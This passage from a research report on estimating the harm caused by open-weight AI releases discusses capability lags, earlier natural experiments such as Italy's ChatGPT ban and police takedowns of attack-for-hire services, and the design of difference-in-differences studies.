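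There is also evidence of organised criminals using closed models, such as the text-message scams that Google linked to Gemini. A few such cases show that criminals use both kinds of model. They don't show how much criminals use each kind, or what would happen if one were unavailable. A seller who keeps getting banned by a closed model's developer could switch to an open-weight model and serve the same customers. The open-weight model would then have sustained an existing service rather than created a new one, but that is still an effect of its availability if the service would otherwise have closed.

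### Why the lag changes

How much an open-weight release adds also depends on how far it is behind the best closed models, and estimates of the open-weight lag vary:

| Source of the estimate | Published | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
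| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Coding, online research and office work | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the tasks. AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-5-month lag on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI gives these simulations less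 weight because it has fewer of them. If the pattern holds, though, open-weight models are further behind at carrying out whole attacks than at the individual skills.

AISI's estimate in July and Barry's higher one in October were based on different tests and models, so the rise doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind. Comparing estimates from the same source is safer, and AISI's own have fallen since 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, doesn't give the lag in months in its summary of GLM-5.2's cyber ability. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks on release but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

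A lag in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving:

Lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in ability ÷ yearly improvement of closed models

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. If open-weight models stay 7 points behind, the lag is 14 months at the slower pace and 6 months at the faster one. The lag can therefore shorten by more than half without open-weight models getting any closer in ability. The pace changed seven weeks after Llama 3.1's release, which is another reason not to compare the months before and after that release.

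The formula is only a rough guide, because closed models improve in jumps. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points and the average lag at four months. It noted that 8 points was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that these jumps make the lag move in cycles. A leading company discovers a new technique and pulls ahead, then other developers work out how it works and catch up. Llama 3.1 405B arrived near the end of one cycle, shortly before reasoning models opened a new gap, and R1 arrived early in the next. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the latest era, which began with models that can carry out long tasks on their own, open-weight models needed 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass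 GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are too few to establish such a rule, and six months isn't half of 8.5. They also warn that developers can easily train their models for public tests, in which case the lag on real work would be longer than the tests show.

### Why a quiet 2024 says little about 2026

The defence of open release from past experience, such as Lambert's remark that earlier alarms "came and went", assumes that the next models will resemble the last ones in the ways that matter. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B scored 129, R1 scored 140 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 152. Harm need not rise in a straight line with such scores. An attack that takes 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulation, succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds independently and the attacker gets one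 try at each:

Chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing each step)³²

A model that completes 90% of steps would finish about 3% of attacks, while one that completes 98% would finish about 52%. Real attackers can retry a step or take over from the model, so their success rate would rise less steeply. Still, a slightly better model can cause a clear rise in attacks even when a weaker one had no visible effect in the data.

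AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. We can't infer from earlier open-weight models what will happen when open-weight models make a similar jump. The closed alternatives have also changed, and the marginal risk of an open-weight model in 2026 depends on the safeguards of the closed models available that year. A study that averaged the effects of every release since 2023 would mostly reflect models that could not have done what people now fear.

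### When competitors respond to a release

An open-weight release that offers similar ability for a thirtieth of the price may also lead closed-model developers to cut prices or launch their next model early. Cheaper and better closed models could then lead more people to misuse them.

R1 may have prompted some closed releases. Google released an update of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking one day after R1, and OpenAI released o3-mini ten days after that. R1 cannot have led either company to create its model, because in December Google had already released the first version of Flash Thinking and OpenAI had presented o3, from the same family as o3-mini. R1 could only have brought the launches forward. Developers do sometimes hold finished models in reserve. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before it released the model. But a launch that comes soon after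 a rival's may have been planned all along, and one day left Google very little time to change its plans.

Whether to count competitors' responses to a release depends on which effect is being measured. Suppose an open-weight release leads directly to 20 extra attacks a month for six months. It also prompts a competitor to launch a closed model two months early, and in those two months people use that model for 15 attacks a month that would not have happened yet. The release's direct effect is 120 attacks, and its total effect is 150, including the 30 from the competitor's early launch.

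| Question (invented figures) | Count the response? | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What did the decision to release the model lead to? | Yes, because the early launch would not have happened otherwise | 150 |
| What did people do with the downloaded weights? | No | 120 |
| What did the weights add, compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service? | Only if the hosted service would not have prompted the same response | 120 to 150 |

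The last question matters most for R1. If competitors were reacting to DeepSeek's low prices and popular app, they would probably have reacted the same way to a closed R1. Their response would then be an effect of DeepSeek's success, and opponents of open weights could not cite it as evidence for their position.

If the competitor had already planned its launch date, the launch is a confounder, and the 30 attacks are not an effect of the release under any definition. The data would look the same as in the first case, where the release prompted the early launch and the launch is part of the effect. A researcher who adjusts for every closed model launched after the release removes the 30 attacks in both cases. The resulting estimate of 120 is correct if the launch was planned and 30 too low if the release prompted it. To tell which happened, the researcher needs evidence of the competitor's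 plans from before the release, such as an announced launch date. Without that evidence, the estimate is a range from 120 to 150.

Competitors' responses can also reduce harm. A company that can no longer compete on price might advertise stronger safeguards or give security teams early access to its best model. A price cut or an early launch reaches the whole market, so it may affect a comparison group as much as an exposed one. If it adds 15 attacks a month to both groups, difference-in-differences subtracts them and leaves only the direct effect of 20 a month, even if the study was meant to measure the release's total effect.

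## What earlier studies did, and why some worked

No published study seems to have used the release date of an open-weight language model to estimate how much harm it caused. Searches for one turn up studies of what programmers did when an AI tool arrived or disappeared, and of what attackers did when police closed the services they relied on. The researchers faced many of the problems that a study of harm would, and some found settings that made those problems manageable.

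### The first LLaMA release

The closest earlier study is *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), which uses difference-in-differences to study Meta's release of the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Habibi measured research activity rather than harm, to find out whether an open release leads other people to do more research or only replaces the weaker models they already had.

The exposed group was about 6,400 people who had contributed code to research papers on large language models, excluding Meta employees. Habibi compared them with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular software projects with no direct link to AI, such as the Godot game engine and the text editor Neovim. Other AI researchers were unsuitable for comparison because language models affected their work too. The study followed everyone's weekly contributions on GitHub, most of them changes to code, over 21 weeks. It left out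 the first week after the release, when the researchers' activity dipped, perhaps because they were trying out the new model.

The language-model researchers' activity rose by 120% relative to the comparison group, with an uncertainty range of about 82% to 159%. The increase was 135% among academics and 89% among industry researchers.

These figures are so large partly because of how Habibi measured activity, which was to average each person's percentage change from their own earlier average. Suppose one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 4, and another stays at 100. Their average percentage change is 150%, but their combined output has risen by only 3%. Habibi chose this measure so that a few very active people would not dominate the result, which is reasonable, but it gives great weight to people who had been doing very little. The absolute increase was 0.78 contributions per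 researcher per week. Anyone studying cyberattacks would face the same choice of measure, because a company that goes from one attack a year to three has seen a 200% increase.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 18 days after LLaMA, so either model could have caused most of what happened in the "after" period. Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data, starting 30 days before LLaMA's release and ending the day before GPT-4's. The estimate fell from 120% to 34%, or to 62% if the calculation allows for different underlying trends in the two groups. Habibi thinks the estimate fell because researchers hadn't had time to make full use of LLaMA, and notes that their activity did not jump when GPT-4 came out. That may be right, but the estimate would also fall if closed models had caused part of the original increase. The shorter window doesn't exclude every closed model, since OpenAI let software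 developers build on the model behind ChatGPT from 1 March.

The release date is also ambiguous. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, and about a week later someone leaked them online for anyone to download. Habibi left out the first week, so the "after" period begins at about the time of the leak, and the estimate combines the effects of Meta's announcement, its restricted release and the leak. A study of harm would need to separate these effects, because few criminals would have applied to Meta for access, but any of them could have downloaded the leaked copy.

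Habibi acknowledges that causal claims are difficult because research on language models was so active at the time, and that there were no direct data on which researchers used LLaMA. The two groups' activity had also begun to diverge moderately before the release. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and the excitement about it surely affected language-model researchers more than people who maintain game engines. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effects of public holidays and changes to GitHub, but not the effect of that excitement. The study is good evidence that these researchers became busier than other programmers in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence of how much of the increase LLaMA caused.

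### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

Researchers studying closed models have found better comparison groups, because a company can offer its model in only some countries or for only some tasks.

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its users were writing about 60,000 posts a week when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 40,000 six months later. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall of a third to ChatGPT, although activity on the site had been declining for years. To estimate what would have happened anyway, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar websites:

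- Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, which deal with university-level and research-level mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.
- The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent called Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

The study covered 48 weeks before the launch and 25 weeks after it. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other websites, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 24%. The effect grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023. A steady decline became visible only eight weeks after the launch, so a one-month study would have found little, even though people were adopting ChatGPT faster than almost any earlier technology.

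This comparison group is plausible because there is a specific reason to expect ChatGPT to have mattered less on each of the four websites. The reasons also differ, which helps. Even if many people in Russia and China were using ChatGPT, that would not affect the mathematics websites, and the result holds without the Russian and Chinese ones.

Some people in Russia and China did get access through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. ChatGPT would therefore have reduced posting on the comparison websites as well, and this spillover would make the estimate too small. For this reason del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. That is too confident, because other errors could make the estimate too large. Stack Overflow was the only website in the exposed group, so anything else that reduced posting there alone would count as an effect of ChatGPT. For example,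 large American technology companies were laying off thousands of workers that winter, which may have affected Stack Overflow more than Segmentfault.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had data up to the spring of 2024, by which time posts had fallen to about 30,000 a week, but they chose not to extend the comparison beyond May 2023. AI models had become much better at mathematics, and people in Russia and China could now use open models and others available locally. The comparison websites were no longer a guide to what would have happened without AI. This is a bad sign for studies of open-weight models, because the spread of such models was one of the things that ruined the comparison group.

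*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* reached a similar result using a different method. It compared the weeks around ChatGPT's launch with the same weeks a year earlier. This controls for seasonal patterns, such as the quiet period around Christmas, but not for events particular to the winter of 2022–23. Questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, but posting on the discussion website Reddit showed no sign of an effect, even in sections on the same topics. This difference makes it less likely that the fall on Stack Overflow came from a general loss of interest in discussing programming online.

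### GitHub Copilot, Python and R

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, launched in October 2021 with support for Python but not R, although people use both programming languages mainly to analyse data. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) matched each of 1,187 Python packages (reusable pieces of software) with an R package that had been about as active before the launch. They then counted commits, the sets of changes that contributors make to a package's code.

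| Method | Extra commits per package per quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Python compared with R, main estimate | 6.8 | 40% |
| Python compared with R, only packages with complete data | 5.5 | 32% |
| Python compared with R, with R packages weighted to follow Python's earlier path | 4.9 | 28% |
| Python in 2020–22 compared with the same packages in 2016–18 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 20% to 27% |

The comparison is convincing mainly because GitHub left R out for commercial reasons, not because R programmers had rejected Copilot or their packages were in decline. The AI model behind Copilot could write R, but according to Yeverechyahu and colleagues, GitHub chose not to support the language because of considerations such as corporate licensing and the cost of customer support. Commercial reasons could still bias the comparison, since a company will tend to support the language from which it expects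 more business, and that language may be growing faster anyway.

Matching packages by past activity can also mislead. Yeverechyahu and colleagues chose the Python packages from the 2,000 most popular, but the R packages from R's entire central collection. An R package that matched a popular Python package's activity may have had two unusually busy years. Its activity would then tend to fall back to normal, which would look like a gain for Python.

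The comparison of Python packages with their own past avoids this problem because it doesn't use R. But it assumes that without Copilot the packages would have developed in 2020–22, during a pandemic, as they had in 2016–18. The estimated increase is smaller but still substantial. Two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the same amount, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

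The study measures the effect of making Copilot available, not of using it. A study of a release decision would also need to measure the effect of availability. Like the Stack Overflow study, this one had to stop when its comparison group became exposed. Its data end with the release of ChatGPT, because R programmers could then get help from AI too.

A developer that publishes weights can't exclude a programming language or a country in this way, because anyone can use the model for anything it can do. The most promising comparison groups for open-weight models therefore come from differences in ability, like ChatGPT's weakness at mathematics, but these differences can disappear within a year.

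### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access. The authority's reasons had nothing to do with how much code Italians were writing, and researchers could look for a second change when access returned.

Even with such a good natural experiment, the published estimates disagree. Within three weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky analysed its first few days in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They later replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers for much longer in *Beyond Code* (2025). All three papers apply difference-in-differences to GitHub activity.

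| Paper | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after, then the next three | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No consistent effect on experienced users' overall output; less experienced users about 10% more likely to record any output, at first |
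| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output fell by 6.4% |

The 50% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. A software release is a finished version of a program that others can install, and only 2.4% of the users made one on an average day. The 2023 paper's main results include 16 estimates, covering four measures of output for two groups of users in two periods, and only this one was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, 16 independent comparisons would still have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Kreitmeir and Raschky call releases their preferred measure, which strengthens the result if they chose it before seeing the data. The general fall in output did not appear in the larger study, which used different measures and more users.

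The two later papers disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper finds that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the first days without ChatGPT. They suggest that the tool had been giving these programmers wrong answers that they struggled to detect and correct. Bonabi and colleagues find instead that access increased beginners' output the most. They argue that a few days are too short to judge, because programmers work in cycles of designing, writing and testing that last for weeks. This is a reasonable explanation, but the studies also used different comparison countries and measured work differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a person did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did each week. The published results don't show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

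The longer study also had to adjust for Easter, which fell in the second week of the ban. Countries observe different holidays around it, so Bonabi and colleagues accounted for the number of working days in each country each week. Besides the effects on output, they found that programmers started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. After it ended, programmers took part in 9.6% more discussions, reviews and reports of problems than before it began.

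Some access remained in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that people quickly turned to VPNs and to Tor, a system for browsing anonymously. GitHub Copilot and some rival chatbots remained available throughout. The papers therefore estimate the effect of making one tool harder to reach while others remained available, not the effect of having no AI. A developer that withholds one open-weight model while its rivals release theirs creates a similar situation.

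No government could repeat this experiment with an open-weight model, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Researchers have measured harm directly in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Attack-for-hire services sell these attacks for as little as $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like an open-weight model without refusals, these services let people without technical skill do something that once required it.

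In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied five years of attacks up to 2019. They modelled the usual trend and seasonal pattern in weekly attacks, then tested whether the number departed from that pattern after each of several police actions. They had to adjust for the seasons because attacks rise over Christmas, when more people play games, and the police often time their operations for the same weeks.

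In October 2016, after a call from an FBI agent, the owner of the online forum HackForums closed the section where these services advertised. Attacks worldwide were lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the 2018 seizures using traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and saw one of the services quickly return at a new address.

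The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 49 web addresses and taking about half of all working services offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on the number of attacks. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the same operations, attacks in some of the data later rose above their level before the first wave.

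The worldwide estimates have no comparison group, but they are more trustworthy than most before-and-after comparisons because the attacks are recorded directly and quickly. Many of these attacks work by reflection. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured computers, forging the victim's address as the sender, and the computers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy computers that look suitable for this and log every attempt to use them. The decoys record an attack within minutes, whether or not the victim reports it or newspapers cover it, so reporting lags and rising attention don't distort the count.

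There were also tens of thousands of recorded attacks a week, and the police actions were abrupt. Vu and colleagues compared several independent sources, including two networks of decoys, data from a security company and the services' own published totals. A fault in one source is unlikely to produce the same fall in all of them.

Even this count has gaps. Collier and colleagues checked it against records from one service, Webstresser, covering a few months in 2017 and 2018. The decoys had detected 97% of the attacks in those records that used three common methods, but only a third of all those that were probably reflection attacks, mostly because they missed one popular method. If a police action made attackers switch from a method the decoys detect to one they miss, the count would fall more than the real number of attacks.

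**Advertisements in Britain.** One police action did have a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for attack-for-hire services. The advertisements warned that the attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

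Comparing Britain with other countries removes the effect of worldwide changes, such as new methods of attack. The comparison relies on British customers mostly attacking British targets, because the advertisements targeted people living in Britain but the data list attacks by the victim's country. If many British customers attacked people abroad, the campaign also reduced attacks in the comparison countries, and its true effect was larger than it appears.

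The police studies give a rough idea of how quickly criminals replace a tool they have lost. When half the attack-for-hire market disappeared, customers and operators made up the loss in about six weeks. Withholding one open-weight model might also have only a brief effect if criminals could easily switch to another. But replacing a model could take much longer, because few organisations can train a leading one, whereas an attack-for-hire service is simple to rebuild.

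### Leaked code and published flaws

Releasing the source code of malicious software resembles publishing a model's weights more closely than closing a website does, because anyone can copy the code and nobody can recall it. The best-known example is Mirai, a program that takes over poorly protected devices connected to the internet and uses them to attack websites. Its author posted the code on HackForums on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, attackers used Mirai against the internet company Dyn, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and PayPal.

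It is tempting to treat the Dyn attack as an effect of the release, but the chronology in Collier and colleagues shows how little can be learned from the date:

| 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Police arrest two men accused of running vDOS, a large attack-for-hire service |
| Later in September | Attackers use Mirai against the website of the journalist who exposed vDOS, in what was reported as the largest attack ever recorded |
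| 30 September | Mirai's author releases the code |
| 6 October | Police arrest two alleged operators of another service, LizardStresser |
| 21 October | Attackers use Mirai against Dyn |
| 28 October | HackForums closes its market for attack services |

The record-breaking attack on the journalist came before the release, so people with the code could already do great damage. In the month after the release, arrests and the closure of the market may have reduced attacks just as the code was enabling new ones. The code's author apparently released it out of fear of arrest, to have an innocent explanation for possessing a copy. When the threat of police action prompts a release, comparing the periods before and after it also captures the effects of the police action on everyone else.

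The decoys can't detect Mirai's attacks, because they pick up only reflected attacks and Mirai floods its targets directly from the devices it has taken over. A researcher using them could have counted reflected denial-of-service attacks accurately for those months and still missed most of the harm the release caused.

Publishing a software flaw creates a different measurement problem. Attackers learn what to exploit, but security companies also learn what to look for. Before publication, those companies may have missed attacks that used the flaw, or recorded them as unexplained intrusions. Recorded attacks would therefore rise on publication even if criminals had been using the flaw at the same rate for months. The same could happen after the release of an open-weight model if investigators learned to recognise when it had been used.

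### Finding the tool instead of comparing dates

Investigators can sometimes avoid relying on release dates by finding the tool an offender used. This works best for sexual images. To make images of a particular person, an offender can train a small variant of an open image model on photographs of that person. Offenders share these variants along with guides to using them. An investigator who finds the variant, the guide and the images together has direct evidence that the model was involved, regardless of its release date. Because of this kind of evidence, Kapoor and Narayanan could describe extensive abuse of open image models in 2023, when the evidence on cyberattacks was still thin.

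The latest counts of AI-generated abuse images, from the IWF and NCMEC's staff, come from people who examined the material, which makes them better evidence than a ticked box on a form. But they don't show how many of the images came from open models. To establish that, investigators would need the offender's files or reliable traces of a particular model in the image.

Text and computer code are harder to trace than images, so investigators usually need to seize a computer or obtain a criminal service's records.

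A trace shows that someone used a tool, but not whether the harm would have happened without it. Researchers studying the attack-for-hire market have evidence on both questions. A leaked database from vDOS listed more than 150,000 attacks and tens of thousands of users, but closing vDOS might not have prevented the next 150,000 attacks, because its customers could have gone to a competitor.

Suppose investigators trace 600 of 1,000 weekly attacks to a group of services, which the police then close. If half of those 600 attacks move to competitors at once, the total falls to 700, so the group's availability had added only 300 attacks a week. If the total returns to 1,000 after six weeks, the closure prevented at most 1,800 attacks, whereas counting traced attacks would give 600 prevented every week indefinitely.

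The same reasoning applies to images. Some offenders caught with an open model would otherwise have used Photoshop or an older program. Others would have lacked the skill or patience, or would have made a few images instead of thousands. Investigators could learn something about this by checking the seized files to see whether the offender had made such images before getting the model, how many, and with what tools.

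Estimates based on traces can also be too low, because investigators find only some of the cases. Collier and colleagues cite a project whose researchers bought attacks from several services to learn what each one's traffic looked like. They could then link only 26% of one common type of attack and 13% of another to particular services, even though this is one of the most closely monitored forms of cybercrime.

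Even a few cases traced to a model can help a study based on release dates. They show which crimes people commit with the model, and so which groups of victims are most exposed. They also give some idea of the delay before misuse begins. If the earliest known crime with a model happened three months after its release, the model is a less likely cause of a rise in crime in the first month, although earlier crimes may have gone undetected.

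## Designing a credible difference-in-differences study

Once researchers know which crimes people commit with a model, they can choose an exposed group and a comparison group and count the harm in each. They then need a statistical model to turn the monthly counts into an estimate. A standard one for counts is:

log(expected harm in group i in month t) = Gᵢ + Mₜ + β × Eᵢₜ

The group term, Gᵢ, covers lasting differences between the groups, such as one having more companies to attack. The month term, Mₜ, covers anything that changes harm by the same percentage in every group that month, such as the Christmas shopping season. Eᵢₜ is 1 for an exposed group after the release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the exposed group's extra change. Because the model uses logarithms, its terms stand for percentage differences, and the release's percentage effect is exp(β) − 1.

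In the invented example, attack reports rose from 100 to 130 in the exposed group and from 80 to 100 in the comparison group. Reports grew by a factor of 1.30 in the exposed group and 1.25 in the comparison group, so the effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04, or 4%, and β is log(1.04) ≈ 0.039. Subtracting the raw numbers gave an effect of 10 reports, which is about 8% of the 120 that method predicts for the exposed group without the release.

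Small groups often have months with no recorded harm, and zero has no logarithm. Many researchers add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, but *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that the estimated effect then can't be read as a percentage, because it depends on the units. One of its examples is a study of bribes that traders paid to customs officers in Mozambique before and after a tariff cut. The estimated effect was −3.7 with bribes measured in the local currency and −0.11 with bribes measured in thousands of dollars.

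Poisson regression avoids the problem by taking the logarithm of the expected count, which is above zero even when the actual count is zero. For the bribes, it works like the calculation for attack reports. The average bribe on goods in the comparison group fell by 75%. The same percentage fall would have brought the average for the affected goods to 2,602 meticais. The actual average was 465, so the tariff cut reduced bribes by 82%. The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution if the researchers allow for extra variation when calculating the uncertainty.

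Poisson regression estimates the percentage change in the average count, whereas Habibi used the average of individual percentage changes. The Poisson estimate suits a study of total harm, but a few heavily attacked companies can dominate it.

### The choice of scale

Researchers must defend their assumption about whether background forces add the same number of events to each group or the same percentage. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show when this choice makes no difference. Parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if the population consists of two parts, either of which may be empty. In one part, exposure is random. In the other, the distribution of outcomes would have stayed the same over time without the release. Neither condition is likely for cybercrime, where attackers choose their targets and the number of attacks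 keeps changing.

Researchers can sometimes tell from the data that the choice of scale matters. Suppose that before a release, 10% of exposed companies suffered exactly one attack a month, and that after it this share fell from 30% to 15% among comparison companies. If trends were parallel on every scale, the exposed share would have fallen by the same 15 points without the release, to −5%, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna found such negative shares when they compared American states that did and did not raise their minimum wages between 2007 and 2015. They found no clear sign of the problem for 2010 to 2015, but passing the test doesn't prove that the scale is unimportant.

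Researchers can make the choice between absolute and percentage changes matter less by choosing groups with similar levels of harm before the release. If both groups start at 100 reports and the comparison group rises to 125, both methods predict 125 for the exposed group. When the starting levels differ, percentage changes usually suit crime better, because a change in the number of active criminals tends to add or remove more events in large groups than in small ones. Researchers should still report the result on both scales.

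### Candidate comparison groups

Five contrasts could separate people or harms that a release affects a great deal from those it affects less:

| Contrast | Exposed group | Likeliest break in parallel trends | Likeliest spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms closed models refuse to help with, against harms they don't | Victims of the refused harms | Closed developers change their safeguards | Offenders also use the open-weight model for the other harms |
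| Countries without official access to closed models, against others | Countries without access | War, sanctions or new local models | Offenders attack victims in other countries |
| Languages the new model newly handles, against languages it still handles badly | Speakers of the newly handled languages | Closed models improve in the same languages | Gangs move from one language to another |
| Tasks the new model newly performs, against tasks it still can't | Users of the software or services those tasks threaten | Closed models learn the same tasks | Attackers change targets, or defenders move staff |
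| Models that hosting sites remove, against models they leave up | Victims of harms that depend on the removed models | Sites remove models after a surge in misuse | Offenders switch to copies or to the remaining models |

In each case, the study estimates how much more the release affected one group than the other. If a release raises harm by 20% in the exposed group and by 5% in the comparison group, the estimate is about 14% (1.20 ÷ 1.05).

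Spillover can also make the estimate too large. Suppose two languages each have 100 frauds a month, and after a release gangs move ten of those frauds from the comparison language to the exposed one. Monthly frauds rise to 110 in the exposed language and fall to 90 in the comparison language, so the estimated effect is a 22% increase (1.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.22), although the total is unchanged.

Researchers could compare crimes that closed models refuse to help with, such as writing ransomware, with crimes they don't refuse to help with, such as sending deceptive advertisements. This comparison comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because an open-weight model adds most where closed models won't help. But such different crimes rarely follow the same trend, and researchers would also need tests from each month showing what closed models refused. If offenders could easily bypass the refusals,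 both groups of crimes would be almost equally exposed to the release, and the estimate could be close to zero even if the release had increased both.

**Countries.** The Stack Overflow study used Russian and Chinese websites for comparison because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries. For an open-weight release, those countries would instead be the treatment group, because people there would gain more from a model they could download. But they may have local closed models and can reach foreign ones through VPNs.

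This contrast also works much better for programming than for crime. Programmers post on a website whose users are mostly in a known country, but crime statistics usually record where the victim lives. If Russian criminals used a new model against German companies, the harm would be recorded in the comparison group.

Contrasts between languages and between tasks are the most promising, because researchers can test the model's abilities and assign the groups before they look at any data on harm. A language contrast suits studies of fraud, where a victim may notice clumsy writing. A task contrast suits studies of attacks on software, if the model can find flaws in one type of program but not in another.

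Closed models are still the main confounder, but the problem can be smaller where open-weight models lagged behind them. If closed models learned to write a language well two years before any open-weight model did, their sudden improvement came before the study's baseline period. Their effect may still be growing when the open-weight model is released, so researchers should prefer languages or tasks with a long lag.

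Researchers can also study removals by checking whether harm falls after a site takes a model down. But sites act when misuse is unusually high, so harm may fall anyway. If a type of abuse averages 100 cases a month and a site acts after a month with 140, a return to the average would look like a 29% reduction even if the removal had no effect. Existing copies also keep working, so this design can at best show what happens when a model becomes harder to find, which is a smaller change than never publishing it.

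### Checking whether the trends were parallel

The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes several ways to address doubts about parallel trends. Researchers can assume parallel trends only among groups with similar characteristics, test whether the groups moved together beforehand, or calculate how their conclusion would change if the trends differed.

The usual test of parallel trends is an event-study plot. Researchers replace β with a separate estimate for every month before and after the release, measured against the last month of the baseline. If the trends were parallel before the release, the estimates for those months should be close to zero. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, the first version of their Stack Overflow study, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) made weekly estimates, 100 before ChatGPT's launch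 and 25 after it.

A plot that shows similar trends in both groups before the release can miss a drift large enough to be mistaken for an effect. Suppose harm in the exposed group is rising by 1% a month relative to the comparison group, for reasons unrelated to the release. Over the six months after the release, this drift alone would produce an average apparent effect of about 3.5%. If each monthly estimate has a standard error of 5%, the plot for the six months before the release would probably show nothing unusual.

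*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined how often this matters in practice. Of 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals, 12 had suitable data, and for these Roth calculated how large a steady drift the usual test could detect. A drift that the test would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the paper's reported effect. With a drift that the test would detect half the time, the worst-affected paper's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

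A simple case shows why the test is so weak. Suppose a study has one estimate from before the release and one from after it, both equally precise, and the release has no effect. A steady drift moves both estimates equally far from zero. If researchers have a 50% chance of detecting the drift in the first estimate, they therefore have the same chance of finding a false effect in the second, ten times the usual 5% false-positive rate.

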